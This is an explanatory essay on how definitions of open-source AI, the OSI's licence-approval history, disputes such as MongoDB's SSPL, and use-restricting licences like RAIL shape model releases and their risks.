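# How definitions of open-source AI shape the way models are released, and the risks

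## What does it mean to release an AI model openly, and who defines it?

An AI model is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from numbers, often billions of them, which a computer adjusts while processing a large body of data. The developer can keep those numbers private and let people use the model over the internet, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Or the developer can publish them, alone or with other materials, so that anyone can run the model on their own machines. People in the industry often call this "open source", a term they took from software. Its meaning there is fairly settled because the Open Source Initiative (OSI), an American non-profit, has published a definition since 1998 and keeps a list of the licences that meet it. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* that AI has no definition that everyone accepts, though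 they call the OSI's Open Source AI Definition of October 2024 an influential reference point.

### The parts of a model

Someone who has the source code of an ordinary program has nearly everything needed to understand it, change it and build it again. A model has more parts, and its developer can publish each of them separately. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, count 17. Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, the proceedings of a workshop that Mozilla and Columbia University convened, go through what access to each part makes possible. In outline:

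| Part | What it is | What a recipient can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers the model learned in training | Run the model on their own hardware, adapt it by further training (fine-tuning) and examine its internals |
| Inference code | The code that turns an input into an output, using the weights | Get the model working, build it into a product and make it cheaper to run |
| Training code | The programs, with their settings, that filtered the data and trained the model | Repeat the training on other data and compare training methods |
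| Training data | The text, images or other material the model learned from | Look for bias or hate speech in the material and, with the training code and enough computing power, attempt to rebuild the model |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Copies of the weights saved at intervals during training | Study when and how the model picked up an ability or a fault |
| Documentation | Technical reports, test results, and "cards" that describe the model and its data | Learn what the developer intended and measured, largely on trust |

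The weights are the most important part of a release, for both use and misuse, because anyone who has them can skip the expensive training that produced them. A model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model, whatever else the developer withholds. Many models that companies advertise as open source offer little more than their weights.

The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) gives an example of what releasing more than a model's weights makes possible. Researchers working with Olmo, a language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, inserted new information into the training data and tracked how the model memorised or forgot it. They needed the full dataset and the checkpoints to do this. Research on how training shapes a model can therefore require more than the weights, but the weights are often enough for the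 many questions that concern only what the finished model will do.

White and colleagues also separate two ideas that the word "open" conflates. Completeness is how many of a model's parts the developer has published, and openness is whether the terms on those parts let people use them freely. Anyone can download the language models GPT-J and BLOOM, but White and colleagues count only GPT-J as open, because it has the OSI-approved Apache 2.0 licence, while BLOOM's licence restricts how people may use the model.

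### Licences, access and recall

The law, chiefly copyright, gives the maker of a work the exclusive right to copy, change and distribute it. A licence is the maker's permission for other people to do some or all of those things, on stated conditions. A developer can separately control who may download the work, using a login page, an application form or a contract. A release has gated access when only people who identify themselves or win approval can get the files.

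Making a model available to the public is separate from giving people permission to use it. White and colleagues cite a count in which about 65 per cent of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, carried no licence, so the public could download them but had no clear permission to do anything with them. Conversely, software can come with permission to use and share it without being offered to the public. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?*, which sets out the free-software movement's criteria, allows a developer to charge for copies or not to distribute a program at all. A developer could therefore give a free program to only ten chosen customers, but could not forbid them to pass it on.

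The legal status of licences for model weights is uncertain. White and colleagues argue that weights are data, while the licences developers usually attach to them, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, cover code. They call this an untested grey area. The Open Source Initiative's AI definition leaves undecided whether weights need a licence or are "free by their nature". Even clear terms can be hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a study from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, reports that Meta's open-weight models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes even though their licence prohibited military use.

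A developer cannot take back weights it has published. Anyone who has downloaded them can keep copying and sharing them indefinitely, even if the developer deletes the original. A company that hosts a model can monitor how people use it, block an abusive customer, fix a fault for everyone at once or switch the model off, but it can do none of this to published copies of the weights. Free-software licences also prevent withdrawal legally, because the GNU Project requires the permission to be irrevocable for any user who has done nothing wrong.

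Many users want this permanence. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025) points out that people who download a model gain autonomy and privacy that access through a company's interface does not guarantee. A scale that the researcher Irene Solaiman proposed in 2023, and that Basdevant and colleagues summarise, places staged releases, hosted services, programming interfaces and downloadable models between fully closed and fully open ones. A developer can withdraw a hosted service or an interface, but loses that option once the weights are downloadable.

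### The four freedoms

Most definitions of open source, for software or for AI, go back to a list that the GNU Project drew up for programs:

- freedom 0, to run the program as one wishes, for any purpose;
- freedom 1, to study how it works and change it;
- freedom 2, to redistribute copies;
- freedom 3, to distribute one's own modified versions.

The numbering starts at zero because the list had only three freedoms around 1990, and the most basic one, left out by oversight, was added later. The OSI restates the list for AI as the freedoms to use, study, modify and share a system, for any purpose and without asking permission.

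A licence that forbids named uses, such as surveillance, conflicts with the freedom to use a system for any purpose. Requiring each new user to apply for approval conflicts with the freedom to use it without asking permission. The GNU Project holds that only the user's purpose counts and that the developer may not impose a different one. It adds that users have no duty to tell the developer, or anybody else, what they are doing.

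To study and change a program, people need its source code, which the GNU Project defines as the preferred form of the program for making changes. The equivalent for an AI model is not obvious. Basdevant and colleagues ask whether the training data is the real source, or whether people would rather modify the model itself. A programmer who wants a chatbot to answer in Swahili will probably start from the weights, while a researcher who wants to trace a chatbot's false claim to its origin will want the data. Much of the disagreement over definitions is about which of these people a definition should serve.

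### Who claims a say

The OSI is the clearest example of a gatekeeper body, an organisation whose approval decides in practice whether other people accept a licence or a release as open. The Free Software Foundation, which backs the GNU Project's definition, is stricter about AI. In its slides for the 2025 developers' conference FOSDEM, it calls for free training data and for users to be able to retrain a model from scratch. Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, uses its own guidelines to decide what may enter its software archive. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) records a proposal to keep models without their original training data or program out of the archive's main section. The proposer withdrew it before a vote, explaining in Debian's *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025) that the community was not ready to decide.

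The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts software projects many companies depend on, has written a licence for models called OpenMDW. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in May that the chipmaker NVIDIA would adopt version 1.1 for future releases in several of its model families. The foundation then applied for the OSI's approval. In *For Approval*, Dolan affirms that the licence meets the OSI's definition for software. The foundation sought this approval even though it is large and already had a major adopter, which suggests that the approval is valuable.

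The Digital Public Goods Alliance keeps a registry of technology that serves the public interest. Mirón Torres (2025) announced in *AI systems as digital public goods* that the registry now accepts AI systems. A system must be open source, and its makers must also have designed it to do no harm, which the four freedoms do not require. The European Commission, the EU's executive, helps enforce the AI Act, which exempts some models under a "free and open source licence" from certain duties. Osborne (2025) wrote in *Practical Tools for Facilitating Openness in AI R&D* that the question of which licences qualify had not yet been settled.

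Only the Commission among these bodies has legal powers. The others cannot stop anyone from publishing a model or calling it open, so they rely on developers, customers and lawmakers to adopt their judgements. Smith and colleagues call this influence definitional power. Some governments now doubt that a yes-or-no judgement suits AI. In June 2026, according to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, the G7 digital ministers rejected the division of models into open and closed, and asked for a shared vocabulary instead.

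### What makes a release hazardous

A way of releasing a model is hazardous if it raises the chance or scale of serious harm compared with the developer's other feasible options. Basdevant and colleagues summarise work on marginal risk, the danger an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models and older technology. For example, a model that helps a fraudster write letters adds little risk if every hosted chatbot will write the same letters. Smith and colleagues cite research that traces many harms less to openness than to how capable and widely available a model is, whoever hosts it.

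Models described as "open" differ greatly in capability. Among the ten text-generating models downloaded most from Hugging Face in mid-2025, Özcan and colleagues found that some were about 400 times larger than others. Size is an imperfect guide to capability, but with a gap this large, a single judgment about "open models" is unlikely to fit them all.

Much also depends on what the developer tested before release. A company can correct a hosted model while it is in use, but it has to test weights before publishing them because any fault found later will already be in the copies people have downloaded. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for such tests in 2025. They warned that one company could do minimal evaluation and then publish a model that another had thought too dangerous to release. They also noted that Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models at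 the time without any public assessment against its own safety framework.

Developers also add safeguards, and whether these last matters as much as whether they exist. Some are separate software, such as a filter that screens questions and answers, and a person who downloads only the weights can run the model without it. Others are refusals trained into the weights. Fine-tuning can remove these refusals at little cost, and Özcan and colleagues describe research in which well-meaning users weakened them by accident.

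A developer has the most direct control over who gets access to a model and when. Gated access limits who receives the model first. In a staged release, the developer gradually offers the model to wider groups or offers stronger versions, with checks between steps so that a bad result at one step can prevent the next.

The last feature is whether outsiders can find faults. Independent researchers with the weights can run tests that a hosted service would block, and with the data and training code they can look for causes. To get a fix, though, each user has to download the corrected version, and someone who prefers the faulty one can keep it.

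The four freedoms in the Open Source AI Definition directly concern access and outside scrutiny. They also protect a user who removes a system's safeguards, because they include the right to modify the system for any purpose. The definition sets no conditions on a model's capability or on testing before release, so a developer could satisfy it with a dangerous model that had never been tested.

### From a definition to a harm

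Whether definitions of open source make AI more or less dangerous depends on three questions: whether a definition changes what a developer chooses to release or how, whether that choice makes the release more hazardous than the alternative, and whether the hazard leads to harm that would not otherwise have happened. Definitions affect harm only if the answer to all three is yes, and evidence for one step is easily mistaken for evidence of another.

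Suppose a company publishes a model's weights for commercial reasons, even though the OSI declines to call the model open source. If a criminal then misuses the model, the release contributed to the harm, but nothing so far shows that the definition contributed to the release. Similarly, if a laboratory removes a model's refusals in an afternoon, the experiment shows that publishing those weights creates a hazard, but not why the developer published them or whether anyone outside the laboratory has done damage with them. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that the world had not yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, and warned against reading that as proof of safety. Their remarks concern whether the hazard leads to harm, not whether the OSI influences releases.

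Paris and colleagues analysed 98 concepts of openness from across the academic disciplines, and they distinguish the properties of an open thing, the actions it allows and the effects people hope it will have. Published training data is a property, inspecting that data is an action, and a safer model is a hoped-for effect. That effect depends on someone inspecting the data and someone else acting on what they find.

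## How did a list of approved licences become a community norm?

The OSI built its authority on software, with a definition that began as Debian's internal rules. In 1997 Debian was committed to an operating system made only of free software, but it had no written test of what was free. Bruce Perens, who then led the project, drafted one. Debian's developers revised it by email for a month, then adopted it as the Debian Free Software Guidelines, part of Debian's *Social Contract* (1997).

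*The Open Source Definition* (Perens, 1999) recounts how Debian's guidelines spread. When the browser company Netscape decided to release its source code, it consulted Eric Raymond, who had written an influential essay on how volunteers build software. Raymond insisted that Netscape's licence follow the guidelines, because otherwise programmers would not take it seriously. In February 1998 a small group met in Palo Alto and chose the name "open source", hoping it would appeal to businesses put off by the term "free software". Perens removed the references to Debian from the guidelines, and he and Raymond founded the OSI that month to promote the resulting definition.

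The Open Source Definition is a list of conditions for licences. A licence must let people pass the software on, with its source code, and distribute modified versions. It may not exclude any person, group or field of use. The rights must apply to everyone who receives a copy, without a further agreement, and cannot depend on the program staying part of a particular product. The licence also may not impose conditions on other software distributed with it. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) added the tenth criterion, neutrality between technologies, in 2004 to deal with licences that users accept by clicking. According to the OSI's own history (2006), it has otherwise changed only minor wording in the definition.

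Programmers held companies to the definition before the OSI had a formal list. KDE, a graphical desktop for Linux, depended on Qt, a library whose owner, Troll Tech, did not allow people to modify it. Critics, including Perens, refused to call KDE open source, and other programmers started a rival desktop and a clone of Qt. By Perens's account, Troll Tech gave way when the clone was about to become useful. It adopted a licence that met the definition, after letting Perens check it in confidence. Perens presents this as a sign of how warmly the community had accepted the definition, but the clone might have led Troll Tech to change its licence even if nobody had written the definition down.

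### A name that nobody owns

The founders had expected to control the term through a trademark. In the Open Source Initiative's *OSI Launch*, Raymond gave the new body the mission to "own and defend the Open Source trademark". Perens had applied for the mark while he was at Software in the Public Interest, the non-profit behind Debian, and later assigned it to Raymond. Tech Monitor's *Open Source Initiative Gives Up on Trademark* reports that Software in the Public Interest disputed the transfer and said it still owned the mark.

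Neither side got the trademark on "open source". In June 1999 the Open Source Initiative (OSI) announced that it had let the application lapse because the US trademark office would almost certainly find the phrase too descriptive to register. In the statement, which survives in its *Open Source Certification* (2007), the OSI offered a substitute mark, "OSI Certified", and conceded that "we must rely on market pressure" to protect the phrase itself. It asked customers not to buy software described as open source unless it met the definition.

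Kyle Mitchell, a lawyer who writes about software licences, found in *Open Source Property* (2020) that the OSI's registered marks contain "open source" only inside longer phrases. In *Intolerance Copyleft Definition* (2023), he adds that he has seen no credible legal theory under which it is unlawful to call a licence open source when the OSI does not. That is one lawyer's opinion, and no court has endorsed it. The OSI's board takes a different view. Without citing any law, it wrote in *The SSPL is Not an Open Source License* that a company "may not" describe software under an unapproved licence as open source, and called doing so deception.

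### How a licence gets approved

The OSI opened a public mailing list for discussing proposed licences in April 1999, as Johnson (1999), in *New Mailing List to Discuss Proposed Licenses*, reported, and had published its first formal list of approved ones by that October. The current procedure, in the Open Source Initiative's *The License Review process* (2006), which it last revised in 2024, runs as follows:

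1. Someone sends the licence to a public mailing list and affirms that it meets the definition. For a new licence they must also explain what gap it fills, compare it with the most similar approved licence and describe any legal review.
2. Anyone can join the list and comment. The submitter cannot change the text during the review, but can withdraw it and submit a new version.
3. After 60 days, or 30 for most revised versions, the OSI's licence committee considers whether the discussion has produced a consensus. If it has not, the committee asks for more discussion.
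4. The committee recommends approval or rejection, and the board votes.
5. The OSI adds an approved licence to the list on its website.

A licence that more than twenty unrelated projects have used for at least five years goes through a lighter version of the review. The process can be hard to follow from outside. One participant on the review list complained that they had no idea when the board had last voted on licences or what it had decided. Berkus replied on the OSI's behalf, in *Some notes for license submitters*, that the organisation knew the email system lacked transparency.

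The ten criteria do not decide every case. The OSI allows reviewers to reject a licence by consensus if they think it fails to ensure software freedom, even when they cannot identify which criterion it breaks. Past approval of similar terms does not bind the OSI. It also turns down new licences that duplicate existing ones, favour the licensor over everyone else, or are impossible to comply with. Perens had called the definition a specification. The OSI's rules give some support to Mitchell's view that it is a manifesto, and that it looks precise only after the OSI has settled the controversial cases.

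The Free Software Foundation, which also writes licences, publishes its own list with comments on each one. Debian decides package by package. When a developer first uploads a program, a team checks its licence against the guidelines and, in hard cases, may consult a public legal mailing list. Debian's volunteers use thought experiments to judge licences, considering whether a castaway on a desert island could comply, and whether a dissident could share a modified program with friends without revealing it to the government.

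The OSI and the Free Software Foundation rarely disagree about a licence. Meloca, Pinto and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Usage, Impact, and Adoption of Non-OSI Approved Licenses*, counted 83 licences on the OSI's list and reported that the foundation regarded all but one, a NASA licence, as free. Debian and the OSI did differ over the Open Software License. The OSI approved it, but Debian judged version 1.1 incompatible with its guidelines, so software released under that version could be kept out of Debian. The licence ends a user's rights if the user sues over patents in the software, and it treats running a program for other people over a network as distributing it. The foundation accepts the licence as free but advises caution, because later versions require distributors to seek recipients' explicit assent, so posting the code on an ordinary mailing list could breach the licence.

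### What makes the list bind

Because the OSI cannot compel anyone, its list matters only where somebody else makes approval a condition of something developers want. Package archives, from which programmers download ready-made components, are in a good position to do this. They are also where the best data is. Meloca and colleagues collected the licences of 657,811 packages, in 4.4 million versions, from three archives in September 2017. CRAN, which serves the statistical language R, makes publishers select a licence. The other two let them type anything or leave the field blank. The percentages here follow from the study's counts:

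| Archive | Must publishers choose a licence? | Declarations under an OSI-approved licence | Declarations with no licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAN (R) | Yes | 97% | Under 0.1% |
| npm (JavaScript) | No | 85% | 11% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | No | 49% | 48% |

The archives also differ in size, age and the kind of people who use them, so the rule may not explain the whole gap. But outright defiance of the list was rare. About a fifth of all declarations fell outside it, and 89 per cent of those had no licence. Only about 2 per cent of all declarations named terms that the OSI had not approved. Publishers switched from unapproved to approved status about twice as often as the reverse on npm and five times as often on RubyGems, mostly by adding the short MIT licence where there had been none.

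It is less clear that these publishers cared about approval. Meloca and colleagues also surveyed 76 npm publishers who had used unapproved licences. Twenty-six said they did not care about the terms, and 43 per cent did not know what using an unapproved licence implied. Twelve thought it might limit adoption of their software. Many developers probably use approved licences because other developers around them do.

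Vendome, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues (2015), in *When and Why Developers Adopt and Change Software Licenses*, found something similar when they asked developers directly. They emailed 2,398 contributors to GitHub-hosted Java projects that had changed their licensing, and 52 completed the survey. Sixteen had picked their first licence because of the community they were contributing to, such as the Apache Software Foundation, which requires its own licence. Ten wanted to allow commercial reuse. Only three said GitHub's licence menu had prompted them to license their project, although another 19 had started before the menu existed. The proportions are rough because there were so few replies, all from Java developers, but they suggest that the norm reaches developers mainly through the projects they join.

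Early code hosts were stricter than GitHub. Google (2010) recalled that SourceForge accepted any OSI-approved licence, while its own service, Google Code, accepted only a few. Google's *Standing Against License Proliferation* (2008) describes how two employees chose the first six in fifteen minutes. Kuhn (2008) complained in *When Will Hosting Sites Allow AGPLv3 Code?* that Google would not accept the AGPLv3, a variant of the GPL for software that people use over a network, until it saw "significant adoption". Google relaxed the policy in 2010. Both hosts treated the OSI's list as the outer limit, but they could not always enforce it. A message in the Open Source Initiative's *Introducing Open Solutions Alliance* says that proprietary developers kept getting onto SourceForge by claiming to use an open-source licence.

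Company legal policies may matter more than any of this, but the evidence for their influence is mostly anecdotal. An OSI board member told Meloca and colleagues that without a vetted list, users would have to hire lawyers to read every new licence. That is plausible, because developers often misunderstand licences. *Do Software Developers Understand Open Source* reports a survey of 375 people, mostly developers, about 42 situations involving three common licences. Their answers matched a legal expert's in 62 per cent of cases, and they struggled most when licences were combined. However, Mitchell (2019), in *Don't Rely on OSI Approval*, advises companies against using the list as a filter, because it includes licences they will not want and leaves out many they will. Only two of Vendome and colleagues' 52 respondents gave company policy as the reason for their first licence.

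Public bodies sometimes write the list into their purchasing rules. The Open Source Initiative (OSI)'s *International Authority & Recognition* (2015) collects examples. A 2018 Canadian government call for proposals required bidders to use the MIT licence or, if they were building on an existing project, that project's licence, provided the OSI had approved it. A 2003 procurement law in the Australian Capital Territory defined open source by reference to the OSI's document. The index also includes private rules, such as the software company Atlassian's policy of giving free products to projects with approved licences. But the OSI compiled the index to demonstrate its own authority, and many entries are only passing mentions in leaflets and glossaries. Government purchasing rules affect suppliers but leave everyone else free to use the term "open source" as they like. Mitchell found no entry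 that gives the OSI a legal right to impose its definition on anyone.

The last channel is public criticism. In 2025 the software company 37signals drew complaints for describing a product as open source under a licence that restricted competitors. One critic, who wrote *OSI Really Did Initiate Open Source* on openpath.quest, proposed on the project's code page that the company use the label "Fair Source" instead. David Heinemeier Hansson of 37signals replied that the OSI had failed to trademark "open source" because the term was already in wide use. Such disputes are easy to find, but they do not show how many companies choose an approved licence to avoid criticism.

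### Companies that broke with the list

The Server Side Public License (SSPL) is the best-known challenge to the OSI's verdict. MongoDB, a database company, submitted it for approval in October 2018. The licence extends copyleft, the rule in the GPL that anyone who distributes a modified program must share its source on the same terms. Under section 13, a firm that offers the program as an online service must also publish the software it uses to run that service, including its management, backup and hosting tools. MongoDB was targeting cloud companies, which its chief executive accused of capturing "all the value" and giving nothing back (The Register, 2019).

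Reviewers objected that MongoDB's Server Side Public License (SSPL) restricted other software, and that firms could not comply because they often had no right to publish every tool they used. MongoDB revised the text in November and proposed another version of section 13 in February. Perens replied in the Open Source Initiative's *Approval* thread (2019) that the main problem remained. Meanwhile, the Linux company Red Hat had decided to drop MongoDB because of the licence. Packt's *MongoDB withdraws controversial Server Side Public License from the Open Source Initiative's* (2019) called this decision a critical blow. In March 2019 MongoDB's co-founder Eliot Horowitz withdrew the submission. He still maintained in *Approval* (2019) that the SSPL met the definition, but accepted that there was no community consensus for approval.

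The review did not change the terms under which MongoDB released its software, but it did lead the company to change its website, which Horowitz promised would make clear that the OSI had not approved the SSPL. The board never voted on the licence, and the stated grounds for objecting to it have varied. Reviewers in 2018 cited the rule about other software, the board in 2021 cited the one about fields of use, and the OSI's current guidance gives the SSPL as an example of a licence nobody could comply with. Critics see this as a sign that the OSI decided first and looked for reasons afterwards. geek.co.il's *Imported Rant* (2024) argues that section 13 is the only important difference between the SSPL and the GPL, and that the OSI's position serves the large cloud providers. Yet section 13 makes a large difference to anyone who runs the software as a service, and the reviewers' complaint that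 nobody could comply was practical.

Elastic, which makes the search software Elasticsearch, announced its own move to the SSPL on 19 January 2021 to stop Amazon from selling its software as a service (Mitchell, 2021, *Righteous, Expedient, Wrong*). The OSI's board condemned the move the same day. Within the week, Amazon was forking Elasticsearch, continuing the last open version as a separate project (Frederickson, 2021, *The SSPL is not a reasonable copyleft license*). Redis, another database company, made a similar change in March 2024, and a fork called Valkey followed. Both companies later added the OSI-approved AGPLv3 as an option, Elastic in August 2024 and Redis in May 2025, while keeping their restrictive licences as alternatives.

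Competition from forks may explain these returns better than the OSI's disapproval does, though three companies are too few to be sure. Elastic took more than three and a half years to return after the board's condemnation. All three companies used a licence the OSI rejected, and MongoDB did not come back. One difference is that Elasticsearch and Redis had been under permissive licences, which let Amazon and others take over the old code on easy terms. MongoDB had used the AGPL, so a fork would have had to keep sharing its changes. The OSI's list probably had more influence on which licence Elastic and Redis chose when they returned. They wanted to call their software open source again, and they chose a licence already on the list rather than defend one they had written themselves. The definition also contributed indirectly to the pressure from forks, because it requires the rights that make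 forking possible.

The Cryptographic Autonomy License tested the OSI's authority in a different way, because the objection came from Perens, who had drafted the OSI's definition of open source. The licence obliges people who run the software for others to give those users access to their own data. Perens thought this went too far, and wrote on the review list that the licence "isn't freedom respecting". He resigned from the OSI in January 2020, when approval looked certain, and said that three existing licences were enough for everyone. *Bruce Perens* (Webster, 1999) reports that he had also left in February 1999, to promote free software independently. The OSI approved the licence in February 2020, and its list remained the standard reference. Developers evidently deferred to the institution over Perens. No customer revolt or rival fork complicates this case, but accepting the decision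 also had little effect on most developers, since few projects use the licence.

### Which of these pressures reach AI models

The strictest channel hardly operates for AI. Hugging Face accepts models under any licence or none, and a large share have none, so it looks more like RubyGems than CRAN. Debian can refuse a model, but people rarely get their models from an operating system's archive, so refusal has little effect on the developer. A host as large as Hugging Face could adopt a rule like SourceForge's, but it has not, and developers can also publish weights on their own sites.

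Company policies and procurement rules carry over to AI models more easily, but they usually refer to the OSI's list of licences. A developer can put an approved software licence such as Apache 2.0 on weights while withholding the training data and code. A lawyer checking the licence against the list would pass that model even if it didn't meet the OSI's separate definition for AI systems. These policies and rules therefore push developers towards familiar, permissive terms, but do much less to make them publish training data and code.

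Public criticism can work for AI as it does for software, since it needs only an agreed meaning of "open source", though that meaning is still disputed for AI. The threat of a fork is weaker. Amazon could keep developing Elasticsearch with the source code and a team of programmers. Anyone can fine-tune model weights already released under a permissive licence, but a rival needs data and computing power to train the next generation of the model. A company that closes its next model therefore has less reason to fear that outsiders will carry on without it.

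## Why do approved licences allow harmful uses, and what became of licences that forbid them?

An OSI-approved licence cannot include a use restriction, a term that forbids named uses such as surveillance or weapons design. Two of the OSI's ten criteria for open-source licences rule out such terms, even when the uses are harmful. Criterion 5 prohibits discrimination against any person or group, and criterion 6 prohibits restrictions on using the program in a particular field, such as business or genetic research.

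The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) says that criterion 5 is meant to attract the widest range of contributors and criterion 6 to keep open source available to commercial users. These aims have little to do with harm. A licence may warn users about export controls, but it may not include those controls in its own terms, even though they are existing legal duties.

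The criteria do not make harmful acts legal. A fraudster who uses an open-source program can still go to prison, but the program's author cannot also sue them for breaking the licence. The dispute over use restrictions is about whether it would be worth giving authors that extra, private means of control.

### The case against use restrictions

Richard Stallman, the founder of the GNU Project, argues in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* that a licence term forbidding a harmful use would not prevent it. A term against fraud adds nothing where fraud is already a crime. A term against torture would matter most where the state itself tortures people, but a developer can enforce a licence only through that state's courts. American courts have dismissed lawsuits by torture victims on national security grounds, and Stallman expects them to dismiss a programmer's lawsuit too.

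He also doubts that copyright, on which free-software licences are based, can be used to control what people do with a program. He thinks this would stretch the law dangerously, and asks whether readers would like books to come with conditions on how they could use the information inside.

Even if such terms were enforceable, developers would disagree about what to forbid. The animal-rights group PETA once proposed a licence that banned using software to cause pain to animals with a spine. Stallman supports medical experiments on animals, so he would not want PETA to succeed. He also opposes bans on military use, because he is not a pacifist and has encouraged armies to adopt free software.

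An operating system contains hundreds of components by different authors. If each author banned something different, users would have to check every licence before every task. Stallman predicts that most would give up and buy proprietary software. He also objects in principle, arguing that developers should have no more control over how people use their software than a pen company should have over what people write. A developer who dislikes a use can decline to write features for it.

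The argument about accumulating restrictions is convincing for an operating system, but weaker for an AI product built on one or two models. AI developers also find it harder to leave out a feature, because they do not add a general-purpose model's abilities one at a time. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) points out that similar image-recognition models can identify faces, find tumours in mammograms or pick out people from a drone. The argument about enforcement carries over to AI best, and it applies most strongly to states.

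### From "Good, not Evil" to human-rights treaties

An early use restriction shows the problem with vague wording. The software for JSON, a common format for exchanging data between web pages and servers, came with a standard permissive licence plus one sentence: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." Contractor and colleagues observe that this condition breaks the Open Source Definition and that most users could easily persuade themselves they were not doing evil. The condition would therefore restrain few people, and a court would have trouble applying it.

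In September 2019 the programmer Coraline Ada Ehmke wrote a more precise restriction into the first Hippocratic License. As quoted in Boing Boing's *The Hippocratic License* (2019), it granted the usual open-source permissions but barred anyone who "actively and knowingly" harmed people in violation of the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. When the OSI pointed out that this was not an open-source licence, Ehmke replied that open source was at fault. According to It's FOSS, she complained that its rules kept developers from stopping organisations like ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, from using their work. She founded the Ethical Source Movement on 7 October, and asked in an account for LeadDev why open source should not aspire to put social good ahead of evil uses.

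The movement has answers to several of Stallman's objections. The Organization for Ethical Source, which maintains the Hippocratic License, concedes that version 3.0 fails the Open Source Definition "by design". To avoid imposing one programmer's morals, the drafters took their standards from human-rights treaties and the International Labour Organization, which most countries have accepted. The licence is also meant to protect the people on whom others use a program, whereas Stallman is concerned with the freedom of the person running it.

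The organisation says a developer could ask a court to order a violator to stop using the software. Version 3.0 of the licence also tries to give victims of abuse a right to sue. This partly answers the worry that a volunteer programmer would never learn of a violation or be able to afford a lawsuit. But the organisation admits that no court has tested the licence, and the partner that drafted it offers free legal advice but not litigation.

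The movement has no good answer to the problem of incompatible terms, and may have made it worse. The Hippocratic License has optional modules on subjects such as labour rights and the environment, so two projects that use it can have different rules. Other people wrote licences about entirely different concerns. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020) describes a Vaccine License that requires users to vaccinate themselves and their children, which is not far from Stallman's joke examples of licences banning spinach or rap music.

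Few projects adopted these licences. The Turing Way's *‘Ethical Source’* calls adoption "relatively limited", and the reaction on the OSI's mailing list was cool. Gil Yehuda (2020), in *Thoughts on the subject of ethical licenses*, wrote that the movement behind them was welcome to exist but did not share many of the OSI community's fundamental values. He advised the OSI to ask the movement's members to return with a clearer message. The movement was asking programmers to give up OSI approval and its advantages in exchange for terms that nobody knew how to enforce.

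### How developers explain their responsibility

Use restrictions might also change what software developers feel responsible for. The closest evidence comes from *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022), a study of a project that makes software for deepfakes, videos in which AI replaces one person's face with another's. The researchers chose the project as an extreme case, and they cite a 2019 count in which 96 per cent of online deepfakes were pornography made without the subject's consent. The project's leaders publicly opposed such uses, but they had released the software under the GPL, which allows any use.

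With the leaders' permission, the researchers used the project's chat server to recruit eleven interviewees, including developers, moderators and users. Most interviews were video calls of about an hour. The researchers also observed the project's discussions, then coded the transcripts for recurring themes.

Several contributors said the licence was one reason they could not prevent misuse. One leader, who had helped choose the licence, said that being free software meant there were no restrictions on use, and "we can't do anything about that". By the time of the interviews, changing the licence would have required the consent of many past contributors, some of them anonymous, but nobody seems to have seriously considered a different one, even hypothetically. A moderator said that giving up open source would "kill the project" because it would get less free help.

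The same thinking affected technical safeguards. Leaders had discussed a filter to block pornography and a watermark to identify fakes, but decided against both because anyone could remove them from the code. They also feared that users would move to a copy of the project with no ethical rules at all. One participant argued that a filter would still stop many people who wanted pornography and had little interest in how the software worked. Widder and colleagues think the commitment to unrestricted use led contributors to dismiss any imperfect safeguard, even though it could still discourage people.

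The contributors published a statement against misuse, refused technical help to people making pornography and banned some who asked for such help. But one leader, who sometimes saw evidence of pornographic use in crash reports, chose not to act on it because the reports helped him fix bugs. Outside pressure had more visible results. After GitHub put the project behind a login page, a leader removed pornographic images and adopted a code of conduct to get the restriction lifted.

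The study cannot isolate the licence's influence because it had no comparison group working under a restrictive licence. Contributors also said that deepfakes were inevitable and that nobody blames a paint manufacturer for an offensive painting, and people at companies with proprietary software make similar arguments. Some contributors may have used the licence to justify what they already wanted to do. Ehmke takes the harsher view, listing the appeal to unrestricted use among four arguments the developers made to deny responsibility. The interviews do show that the norm can make a decision feel like a fixed rule, at least in one small project.

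### Restrictions that travel with the model

AI developers had a stronger reason than most programmers to look for a compromise. In 2019 OpenAI at first published only a small version of its language model GPT-2, because it feared that people would use the full version to write deceptive or abusive text. Contractor and colleagues wanted an option between withholding a model and releasing it without conditions. They proposed what became known as Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), which allow people to use a model but forbid specific uses.

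Some of the terms they suggested concern a model's weaknesses more than its users' morals. For example, their sample licence for a weather model forbids using it outside the north-eastern United States, because IBM trained the model on data from that region and it forecast badly elsewhere. Stallman's point that a ban on crime is superfluous does not apply here, because relying on a bad forecast is usually legal. Such a term works partly as a safety warning that users have to accept.

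The most common licences that forbid harmful uses, called OpenRAIL, use the GPL's copyleft technique to preserve those bans rather than access to source code. Anyone may use, change, sell or share the model, but whoever passes on the model or a modified version must include the same restrictions in their own terms. If one company fine-tunes the model and another builds a product on the result, the original restrictions should still bind the second company and its customers.

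Two prominent releases in 2022 made these licences popular. The licence for BLOOM, a multilingual language model, banned uses including breaking the law, spreading verifiably false information and predicting whether a person would commit a crime. The image generator Stable Diffusion had a similar licence, and thousands of people made their own versions of the model. Bans on particular uses conflict with the OSI's later definition of open-source AI.

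McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, counted the results on Hugging Face, among models that had a licence:

| Date | Models under a RAIL licence | Share of licensed models |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24% |

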